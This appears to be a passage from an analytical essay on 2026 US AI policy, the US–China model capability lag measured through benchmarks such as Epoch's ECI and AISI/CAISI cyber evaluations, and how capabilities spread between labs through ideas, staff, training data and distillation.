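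The White House's main response to the September appeals was an accord with AI companies. On September 29, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

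Each company promises four layers of checks. It will monitor its models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team will confirm that these controls work, and an independent auditor or evaluator will also assess them. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method.

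This covers part of what Amodei wanted in his first step, and he later wrote that the accord advocated similar measures across the industry. But the commitment on auditors, as The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes it, does not include giving them an employee's access. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. The accord therefore addresses the concern that companies do not check their systems properly, but not the request to slow down. According to InfoCom, Amodei objects to voluntary promises because a single company that backs out can endanger the public.

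The signers wrote that as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." On the same day, Trump signed an executive order that dealt mostly with terminology. It directed the government to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. Trump says he prefers the new term because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake.

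In early October, Trump also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). Choosing an intelligence chief suggests the White House sees AI largely as a national security matter.

The September summit produced the only formal step toward cooperation with China. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue for exchanging views on risks and benefits. The two governments also agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the next exchange was due by November, apparently at the APEC meeting.

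Such a channel could help if, for example, an AI system in one country attacked computers in the other and officials had to work out quickly whether the attack was deliberate. It doesn't commit either side to slowing down or letting the other inspect its laboratories. Trump also ruled out closer technical cooperation, arguing that a country in the lead should not open up its work.

The November meetings seem to have added little. Trump used his speech in Shenzhen to oppose global rules. Eleven days later, Amodei praised the White House's dealings with China, citing the steps taken in September. This evidence is indirect, and officials may have made progress in private.

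China's public position was not much closer to Amodei's. Xi said during the Washington visit that AI must develop under human control, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. He had mentioned a global pact on governing AI at a BRICS meeting in New Delhi, presumably the kind of arrangement that Trump calls globalist regulation. China's Global Times attacked Amodei's essay as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in the blogger Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The accusation had some basis, since Amodei asks Beijing to cooperate on safety while asking Washington to tighten its controls on chips for China.

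### How much of the refusal rests on China?

The officials and their allies gave four main reasons for refusing. They said that China would benefit, that the dangers were exaggerated, that regulation was harmful or unnecessary in itself, and that the companies had selfish motives. The table shows which reasons appear in the statements above.

| Date (2026) | Speaker | China | Risks exaggerated | Against regulation | Companies' motives |
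|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Sacks | yes | | yes | yes |
| September 13 | Trump | yes | yes | | |
| September 13 | Sacks | | | yes | yes |
| Mid-September | Johnson | yes | | | |
| September 14 | Trump | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| September 14 | Vance | | | | yes |
| September 26 | Trump | yes | | | |
| November 19 | Trump | | | yes | |

China appears in five of the eight, more than any other reason. But the table covers only the words reporters quoted, and it can't show which reason mattered most to the speaker. A better test is whether the White House would have agreed to slow down if it had not been worried about China.

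If the United States were a year and a half ahead, as Trump estimated, it could slow down for several months and still be comfortably in front. A slowdown looks much riskier on Sacks's shorter estimate. Yet Trump used his larger estimate as a reason to keep going. Someone mainly concerned with staying first should become more willing to slow down as the lead grows, at least up to a point.

Trump's speech in Shenzhen is also hard to explain by competition alone. An agreement that bound both countries, if inspectors could verify it, would remove the danger that China would race ahead while American companies waited, yet Trump opposed "any form" of global regulation without making an exception for one. He may doubt that China would keep its word, and Amodei also acknowledges that verification is a serious problem. If so, one would expect Trump to ask for better verification, but in the remarks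 quoted from Shenzhen he objected to the regulation itself.

The administration has also preferred light regulation since its first days in office, well before this dispute. Trump expects AI to strengthen the US economy, and a slowdown would threaten some of that growth. Stocks slipped on the morning of September 14 because investors thought demand for chips and data-center construction might fall.

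The suspicion of the companies would remain even if China were far behind, and it has some basis. Anthropic went public in mid-November, in what Bloomberg called the biggest initial offering in history, and a reputation for caution may help it with customers and investors. Large companies can also handle audits and waiting periods more easily than small ones. But a limit on the most capable models first affects the companies that build them, and Anthropic's six-week delay shows that it was willing to accept some of that burden.

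The critics also disagree about what regulation would do to these companies. Sacks thinks it would protect them from competition, while Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rules could hardly do both, though different rules might. The attack on motives therefore looks more like distrust of Amodei and his company than a settled view of how the rules would work. The administration had quarreled with Anthropic before, and the Pentagon had tried to label its models a security risk.

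Competition with China probably matters more to people outside the White House than to those inside it. Johnson gave it as his main objection and was open to agreeing on safeguards, so a convincing case that China would not overtake the United States might change his position. Such a case would also deprive Trump and Sacks of their most widely shared argument, but their objections to regulators and to Anthropic would remain. Officials worried about China also had other ways to respond, such as the sanctions Treasury Secretary Bessent had raised in July, which would put pressure on Chinese developers without changing the pace of American ones.

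China is the main public reason for the refusal, but probably doesn't fully explain it. Better evidence about the race would matter most in Congress.

### Congress after the midterms

In September Congress had no firm plan. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as meeting political intransigence in Washington. Leaders of both parties said something should be done, but proposals ranged from rules on biological and nuclear dangers to a ban on superintelligent AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wanted immediate action and accused Republicans of abandoning their responsibility. Ro Khanna, a Democratic representative from California, went further than Amodei and called for a full pause on self-improving AI.

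Many voters opposed new data centers, and candidates in both parties had to respond to them during the campaign. Others worried about jobs and their children's education. These concerns made AI a political risk for an administration that had tied itself closely to the industry's growth, though they did not amount to support for slowing frontier AI development.

Democrats won sweeping victories in the November elections. Bloomberg reported in The Business Times that these results, together with growing public concern about security and the economy, have made Congress more likely to pass safety legislation, but it did not estimate how likely. Passage was unlikely to begin with, and Trump can veto any bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need many Republican votes to pass a law he opposed, or would have to attach it to a bill he wanted to sign.

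A law based on the September accord would have the best chance of passing, because Trump and six companies have already endorsed the accord's contents. Mandatory audits could pass if they followed its terms. A 60- to 90-day wait or a power to halt training would be much harder to pass, since both would directly slow US developers and prompt the objection about China.

The AI measures furthest along at the end of November would restrict China instead. Lawmakers were negotiating over whether a defense bill that must pass before the end of the year should include three bills on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. Anthropic and OpenAI both support the three bills.

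## How many months behind are Chinese models?

Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. The estimates differ because researchers test different skills and use different rules for deciding when one model has matched another. The lag also changes abruptly whenever a lab in either country releases a strong model.

### Two kinds of lag

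The usual measure of China's lag is the time since the US first had a model as good as China's best today. This backward-looking lag depends only on past results. The forward-looking lag is the time Chinese developers will need to match today's best US model, so it remains a forecast until one of their models does. The two lags would be equal if both countries improved at the same steady pace, but the forward-looking lag is longer if the US is pulling away.

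Both require a common scale, because developers test their models on different sets of benchmarks (standard tests). The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results into one score per model. The commentator scaling01 describes the method, which researchers originally developed for human test-takers, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). A statistical model estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's capability by finding the values that best explain all the results together, so the AI models don't all have to take the same tests. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

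To turn such scores into months, we can compare Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on July 16, 2026, with earlier US models. K3 scores 157.3 in Epoch AI's data of September 1. GPT-5.3 Codex, which set a US record on February 5, scores 156.2, and GPT-5.4 Pro, which took the record on March 5, scores 158.6. US developers passed K3's level between those dates, so K3 was between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind at release.

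The day before K3 came out, China's best model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, at 153.6. The first US model to score higher, GPT-5.2 Pro, had come out on December 11, 2025, which put the lag at 7.1 months. K3 cut it to 4.4 months overnight. No Chinese model beat K3 that summer, so the lag then grew by a day every day and reached 5.9 months by September 1. The lag can change this much even when both countries advance at a steady pace. According to Axios, US AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of six to 12 months, which helps explain why K3 came as such a shock.

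A strong US release makes the forward-looking lag jump in the same way, because it gives Chinese developers a higher target. To smooth out the jumps, scaling01 fitted trend lines to each country's leading models. Based on these trends, China was 6.1 months behind in July, and Chinese models would reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its release. The forecast is rough because it relies on an estimated score for Mythos Preview and on an early score for K3 that was almost two points below Epoch's later one.

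### Measurements of general capability

Every model that led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 2023 through 2025 was American, according to Epoch AI. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best Chinese model's score and measured how long it had been since the top US score was no higher, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest early in the period because no Chinese model passed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, until May 2024.

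The US government's AI testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a similar statistical method but runs the tests itself. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April, was about eight months behind and roughly as capable as GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. It tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times V4 Pro's.

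Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, did somewhat better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025, a lag of about six months. The previous autumn, CAISI (2025) judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be China's best model but still behind the leading American ones.

None of these results supports President Trump's estimate in September 2026 that the US was at least a year ahead. The results are much closer to David Sacks's estimate of six to nine months.

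The figures from late November are less certain. Tom's Hardware reported that Epoch AI had found Zhipu's GLM 5.3 to be six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It also cited an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that rates AI models. Claude Fable 5.2 led this Intelligence Index with 65 points, and the highest-scoring Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47.

Converting that 18-point gap into months requires knowing when a US model first scored 47 on the same version of the index. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the preceding weeks, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the benchmarks it added, including one that measures how often a model is likely to make things up. On the version used in July, scaling01 had estimated that Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. He considered the index a measure of everyday usefulness because 58% of its weight went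 to coding and to tasks that models carry out on their own.

### Why Epoch's open-model lag is only four months

Epoch also compares open-weight models with closed ones, which is a fair stand-in for the US-China lag because nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the leading US models are closed. Epoch found that the best open models were four months behind on average from January 1 to May 28, 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The average difference in scores was 8 ECI points.

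These two numbers seem inconsistent. The frontier has risen by about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, so gaining 8 points should take about seven months (8 ÷ 14 × 12).

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch decides that an open model has caught up. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates them many times from random samples of the underlying test results. An open model counts as having caught up with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations, so it can count even when the closed model is probably better. When Epoch instead required the open model to have a higher ECI score, the lag rose from four months to six.

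The remaining month or so probably arises because the 14-point rate assumes steady progress, while the record stays level for weeks and then jumps. Epoch also starts counting from the last day the matched model held the record, not from the day it was released.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 shows both effects. It scored 151.6 in the data Epoch used for this comparison. On April 23, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4.

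- The difference was 7.8 points. At 14 points a year, that is 6.6 months.
- K2.6 had passed GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 but not Gemini 3 Pro, which took the record on November 18. Counting from that date gives 5.1 months.
- K2.6 was less than two points behind Gemini 3 Pro. If it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations, which is plausible, the count starts on December 11, when GPT-5.2 Pro took the record. The lag is then 4.4 months.

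The four-month figure is a cautious estimate of how long open models have been clearly worse. The six- and seven-month figures are better estimates of how long ago US developers had a model of equal ability, which is more useful for judging how long a slowdown would take to use up the American lead.

### Cybersecurity

Governments have looked especially closely at cyber skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put recent open models four to seven months behind the frontier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

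The first test had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one that was five months older. The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

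V4 Pro did even worse on the long attack, falling below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not a leading cyber model even then. Its lag on that attack was therefore more than seven months, outside the range the institute gives for the two models. The institute treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them, and a model can also fail at a long attack by losing track of its plan.

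K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the best US models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser, K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so for 20 flaws on average. The assessment, as updated in August, doesn't estimate the lag in months, so it doesn't confirm the figure of about six months that circulated after K3's release.

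### How a gap of 3 percent can mean many months

In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that the performance gap between the two countries' top models had shrunk to around 3%, "the lowest on record". A few days earlier, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) had reported a matching calculation by Bloomberg Intelligence, an American research firm. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, 2.8% below the 83.4 scored by Anthropic's best model. Bloomberg put the gap at about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year.

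This capability gap can be correct even if China is half a year behind, because a percentage difference in scores doesn't measure time, and its size depends heavily on the test. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, V4 Pro's score was 3% lower on a set of high-school competition math problems (97% versus 100%) and 44% lower on a test of rewriting programs in another language (44% versus 78%). CAISI put the overall lag at eight months.

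Easy tests hide differences between models because no model can score above 100%. Once the leading model is close to 100%, the model behind it keeps catching up in score, even if the leader is improving just as fast at harder work. The models were not quite that close to 100% on LiveBench, but the choice of comparison still matters. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points and Anthropic's lost 16.6. The difference is 2.3 points, but DeepSeek's model lost 14% more points than Anthropic's.

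The ECI has no such ceiling, but percentages are just as misleading there because the scale's zero point is arbitrary and doesn't represent a complete lack of ability. In Epoch's September data, Kimi K3 scored 3.2% below Claude Fable 5. That gap was 5.2 points, and at the frontier's recent pace, a gain of that size takes more than four months.

Bloomberg's figure shows that DeepSeek had a strong model for the kinds of questions in LiveBench. But V4.1 Flash ranked sixth, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

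### What could make the lag look shorter or longer than it is

Developers can train a model on problems much like those in a public benchmark, which improves its score more than its ability to do the work the benchmark is supposed to represent. US companies have the same incentive to do this, so it affects the measured lag only if Chinese developers do it more.

There is good evidence that published benchmark results understate the lag. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as US models released two months earlier. On tests that CAISI chose in advance, some of them unpublished, it was eight months behind. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which came out in April and May, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on its own software test. Epoch AI also warns that open models tend to do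 worse on private benchmarks, so its own estimate of the lag may be too short.

The lag also varies by skill, so any single figure is an average of very different lags. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for it, and beat Claude Fable 5 on 12. According to scaling01, K3 matched Fable at writing efficient code for AI chips. But it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. Moonshot's list included little serious mathematics and no cyber tests, an area where K3 was weak.

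K3's strengths matter for the race because better chip code makes experiments cheaper and faster. China could therefore be closer to the US in automating AI research than its average lag suggests, though it could be further behind in cyberattacks.

Release dates can hide part of the American lead. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before outside partners did. scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's ECI at 161, though the February version may have differed from the one Anthropic later described. In Epoch's data, the first US model at that level is GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 23, so the public record is about two months late. The delay didn't affect K3's backward-looking lag, since K3 was not yet near that level, but it will shorten the measured lag of the first Chinese model to reach it.

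Chinese developers seem to spend less time on safety tests before release, so their models probably reach the public sooner after training. scaling01 thinks this could add another month to the real lag. The size of this effect is a guess, because outsiders rarely know when a company finished training a model. A Chinese company may also have a finished model but too few chips to serve it to customers, in which case its release dates make it look further behind than it is.

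Some errors make Chinese models look weaker. UK AISI says that it probably underestimated open models slightly because it did not adjust its setup to get the most out of them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10% when it left out instructions that Zhipu recommends, though it included them in its final results. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls and so has an interest in showing that China is behind. But UK AISI's own tests also found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, so there is little sign that this interest distorted CAISI's results.

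The published lags are probably too short. Errors that make Chinese models look better are larger and better documented than those that make them look worse, and the unpublished tests show the longest lags. For general capability in 2026, six to eight months is a more reasonable estimate than four.

### Has the lag narrowed since 2024?

Chinese models have already passed most of the earlier US records in Epoch's data, so the lag can also be measured forward from each record without a forecast. For each US model that set an ECI record, the table shows how many months passed before a Chinese model scored higher, using Epoch AI's scores as of September 1, 2026.

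| Year of US record | US records | Records beaten by a Chinese model | Shortest wait | Longest wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6 | 6 | 4.2 months | 7.2 months | 5.7 months |
| 2025 | 7 | 7 | 3.8 months | 9.4 months | 6.8 months |
| 2026 (to September 1) | 4 | 1 | 5.3 months | not yet known | not yet known |

The averages show no narrowing. They rise by about a month, but many of the scores are too close for this to prove that the lag widened. The shortest wait in the table ended when an Alibaba model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by about a tenth of a point. The longest was for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, which no Chinese model passed until Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. The 2026 row is misleading because it can include only records that were beaten quickly. It leaves out GPT-5.4 Pro's score, which had stood for almost six months.

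China's large improvement came before this, during 2024. Early that year it still had no model as good as GPT-4, which was about a year old. By the end of the year, its developers were matching US records within about half a year. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly found in December 2025 that open models had been catching up for two years and were four to eight months behind.

The strongest evidence that the lag narrowed after 2024 comes from cyber skills, where it fell from between six and ten months to between four and seven. But GLM-5.2 matched US models that came before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability the British institute had ever seen. K3's results suggest that Chinese developers had not repeated those jumps by the summer.

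The lag fell sharply during 2024 and has since held at a little over half a year, with a brief dip when K3 came out. It may have started to widen in late 2026. Tom's Hardware forecasts that it will reach as much as nine months as restrictions on chips and distillation take effect, but the Artificial Analysis scores are too hard to compare over time to confirm this.

The lag held steady even though the frontier began advancing faster. The frontier rose by about 6 ECI points a year before the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024 and by about 14 points a year afterwards, so a six-month lag grew from about 3 points to about 7. To stay half a year behind, Chinese developers had to more than double their own rate of improvement, and they did so with far less compute than their American rivals.

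## How does a capability pass from a US model to a Chinese one?

An AI capability can reach China through published ideas, employees who know how to build it, training data that has become cheap, a model's answers, or stolen files. Once one Chinese developer has the capability and publishes its model, others can often get it from that model. Epoch AI argues that a route narrows the gap only if it helps the follower much more than the leader. Ideas and staff move in both directions, so they narrow it less than one might expect. Distillation, which is training on another model's answers, mostly helps the follower, because the company with the best model has no better one to learn from.

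### Ideas and staff

OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. Several other developers had their own within months, and some used several times less compute to train them. DeepSeek's R1 came out four months after o1. Learning that something is possible helps rivals because they can then put effort into it with more confidence. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

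A lab can benefit from a leader's idea without training on text from the leader's model. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a small August 2024 model from Alibaba, which was too old to have learned from o1's reasoning. The model then scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, a difficult American high-school mathematics contest, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own post-trained version, according to the supplement to DeepSeek's Nature paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

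Copying an idea still takes time and compute. Even a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, during which the leader would keep improving. Epoch AI also notes that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. They would have little reason to do so if they could get complete training methods from their rivals.

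American companies can copy Chinese ideas just as easily, especially when the developer publishes its methods. DeepSeek, for example, published a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. The usual method trains a second large model alongside the first, and GRPO saves memory and compute by leaving the second one out. ChinaTalk acknowledges that China has produced important efficiency gains of this kind, but says American innovations far outnumber them.

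Some useful ideas are never published. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told senators that a valuable secret about training may fit in a single sentence, and that researchers often take such secrets to a new employer (Toner 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). The new employer gains the knowledge as soon as the researcher starts work, but it goes out of date as the former employer develops newer methods. Researchers also move toward the companies with the most compute, and most Chinese researchers at US institutions have stayed there, so this route probably helps the United States at least as much as China.

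### Training data and practice environments

Developers buy many of their reinforcement learning tasks as "environments", such as a copy of a software project with a bug to fix and tests that check whether the fix works. They also buy specialized datasets, often written by experts.

The leading US companies pay a premium for the newest training datasets and environments. According to ChinaTalk, sellers often offer them more widely and much more cheaply some months later. A follower that waits can therefore train its model on the same material for less money.

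It is unclear how much Chinese developers use this route. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that China's own industry for expert data and environments is underdeveloped. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) takes this as a sign that Chinese developers get such material from American models instead, but they could also be buying American datasets late.

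### How distillation works

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. In distillation, a developer trains its own model, called the student, to make the answers of the stronger model, called the teacher, as probable as possible. If the question is x and the teacher's answer is the series of tokens y₁ to yₙ, training adjusts the student's parameters to maximize this sum:

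log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the question and the answer so far. Pre-training uses the same objective on ordinary text. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Alibaba's cloud division, describes training on a teacher's answers as a widely adopted method.

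An older form of distillation, which Google researchers introduced in 2015, trains the student to match the teacher's probability for every possible token, not just the teacher's final choices. If q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and p(v) is the student's, training minimizes −Σ q(v) log p(v) at each position, summed over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose a teacher model has just reached an odd result in a mathematics problem. It might give "Wait" a 60% probability of coming next, "So" 30%, and all other tokens combined 10%. If the teacher then writes "Wait", a student model trained only on the text learns just that choice, while one trained on the probabilities also learns that "So" was a reasonable way to continue.

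A company that distills a closed American model normally has to train on the model's text, because a paid interface doesn't return the full set of probabilities for each next word. The company can recover some of the missing information by asking the same question many times, though it must pay for every answer. If the model gives "So" a 30% chance of coming next, about three in ten answers would continue with "So". Epoch AI considers "distillation" an inaccurate name for training on text alone, although most people now use the word that way.

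### Four uses of a stronger model

CNAS describes four ways a developer can use a stronger model. The most common is to have it write training data. The stronger model can invent problems and tasks as well as solve them, so a developer can request data that targets a particular skill, such as repairing software.

The second is to collect chains of thought. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, which teaches a student model almost nothing about how to solve other problems. The reasoning shows which approaches the teacher model tried, how it checked them and when it abandoned one. Many US developers hide their models' full reasoning for this reason, though users have sometimes tricked the models into revealing it.

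Hiding a model's reasoning does less to protect its programming ability. ChinaTalk points out that when a model works on a customer's software, the customer can see each file it edits and each test it runs. An AI developer can save these actions, keep the attempts that pass the tests and train its own model on them.

A stronger model can also clean the data used to train a student model. It can remove duplicates and junk from pre-training text, or find subtle mistakes in worked examples. The student then learns from better material, even if it never trains on text the stronger model wrote.

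Finally, a stronger model can grade the student's own attempts during reinforcement learning, and those grades determine which attempts are rewarded. A simple program can check a sum, but it takes a capable model to judge whether a large program still does everything it should after being rewritten in another language. Because the student isn't imitating the grader, it could in principle find a better solution than the grader would have written.

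DeepSeek has used its own models in this way. When simple rules could not check an answer, it gave its V3 model the question and a reference answer, and had V3 judge whether the new answer was correct. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on its R1 model, also describes asking V3 which of two answers was more helpful. DeepSeek repeated each comparison four times and varied the order, since a model may favor whichever answer comes first. It used 66,000 of these comparisons to train an automatic grader.

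A developer can start collecting answers on the day a new model goes on sale. According to Anthropic, as cited by CNAS, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Turning the answers into a better model takes longer, but not necessarily very long. By November 2024, two months after o1's release, a team based mostly in Shanghai (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) had fine-tuned a model on tens of thousands of examples distilled from o1 and reported strong results in mathematics.

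### What distillation achieved with DeepSeek-R1

The best-known public experiment used a Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, as the teacher. DeepSeek says R1 itself did not learn by copying other models' answers, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Even if that is right, the experiment shows what a developer can gain by training on a stronger model's text.

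DeepSeek assembled 804,745 examples, about 600,000 of them reasoning problems, mostly in mathematics and programming. An intermediate version of R1 answered each problem several times, and DeepSeek kept only the answers that were correct and easy to read. The other 200,000 or so covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens each, so the whole set came to about 4.3 billion tokens, roughly 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, the model underlying R1.

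The company then trained several smaller models, including four from Alibaba's Qwen family, on these examples, with no reinforcement learning at this stage. The table shows how often each model gave the right answer on its first attempt. MATH-500 is an easier mathematics test than AIME, and GPQA Diamond consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions. For comparison, the table includes GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering.

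| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o | not public | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

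The 32-billion-parameter student achieved 91% of the AIME score of its teacher, R1, with about a twentieth of the parameters. The difference in size is smaller in practice, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token.

The Hindustan Times reports a similar result from a study published in July 2026. A small DeepSeek model roughly tripled its score on a popular mathematics test, from 14.6% to 45.8%, after it was trained on 800,000 of the stronger model's examples. The newspaper does not name the test or give the small model's size, so the result can't be compared directly with those in the table.

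### Why imitation costs less than discovery

In reinforcement learning, a model has to find a good answer before it can learn from one. DeepSeek had the first version of R1, called R1-Zero, attempt each question 16 times. In simplified form, a correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0. Training then compared each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

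If four of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.7, so training makes it more likely, and each wrong answer has one of about −0.6, so training makes it less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the question, though the developer has still paid to generate them.

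A model often fails every attempt at a hard problem. If it has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has only about a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. Copying a good solution to such a problem takes much less computing than finding one. A teacher model's solution also gives the student model something to learn at every token, while the basic reward indicates only whether the whole answer was right.

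R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million answers. The model had to write each answer one token at a time. A student model trained on a teacher's answers doesn't have to write them, so its chips can process all the tokens in an answer at once, which is much faster.

Researchers have compared distillation and reinforcement learning on the same starting model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected 920 old AIME problems and had R1 write one solution to each. They kept even the wrong solutions, which were about 15% of the set. Training on these solutions raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 16.8% to 61.2%. Other teams had used reinforcement learning to train three models from the same starting point, with between 8,000 and 57,000 problems. Those models scored between 27.3%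 and 50.6%. DeepSeek also got a higher score from distillation in its own comparison, where the 32-billion-parameter model reached 72.6%, compared with 47.0% from reinforcement learning alone.

The 920 examples brought the model most of the way to the score that DeepSeek's student models of the same size reached with 800,000 examples, although the two teams used somewhat different test settings. A short demonstration of how to work was apparently enough for the model to make better use of what it already knew. The distilled model used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" much more often than the models trained by reinforcement learning, and it changed its approach more often. When the researchers blocked those words, its scores fell only somewhat, so it had learned more than a style of writing.

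These comparisons leave out the cost of training the teacher model. They show why a follower can save money through distillation, but they don't show that distillation could replace reinforcement learning for everyone.

### What distillation does not pass on

Small models distilled from much larger ones lose breadth. The smallest distilled Qwen model scored three times as high as GPT-4o on AIME but much worse on science questions, where it got 33.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It had learned to work through math contest problems without gaining GPT-4o's range of knowledge. Epoch AI would be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of skills. This limit matters less for the leading Chinese models, which are very large.

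The skills may also work better on tests than in real work. OpenAI's "mini" models, made from its larger ones, often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual recall. Chinese models likewise come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles. CNAS says this pattern is consistent with distillation, but also with developers putting their limited compute into commercially useful skills.

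Researchers disagree about what a student model needs to learn to solve problems it previously couldn't. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) attributes this new ability to ways of reasoning that the student picks up from its teacher. It found no such improvement from reinforcement learning, which mainly made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes.

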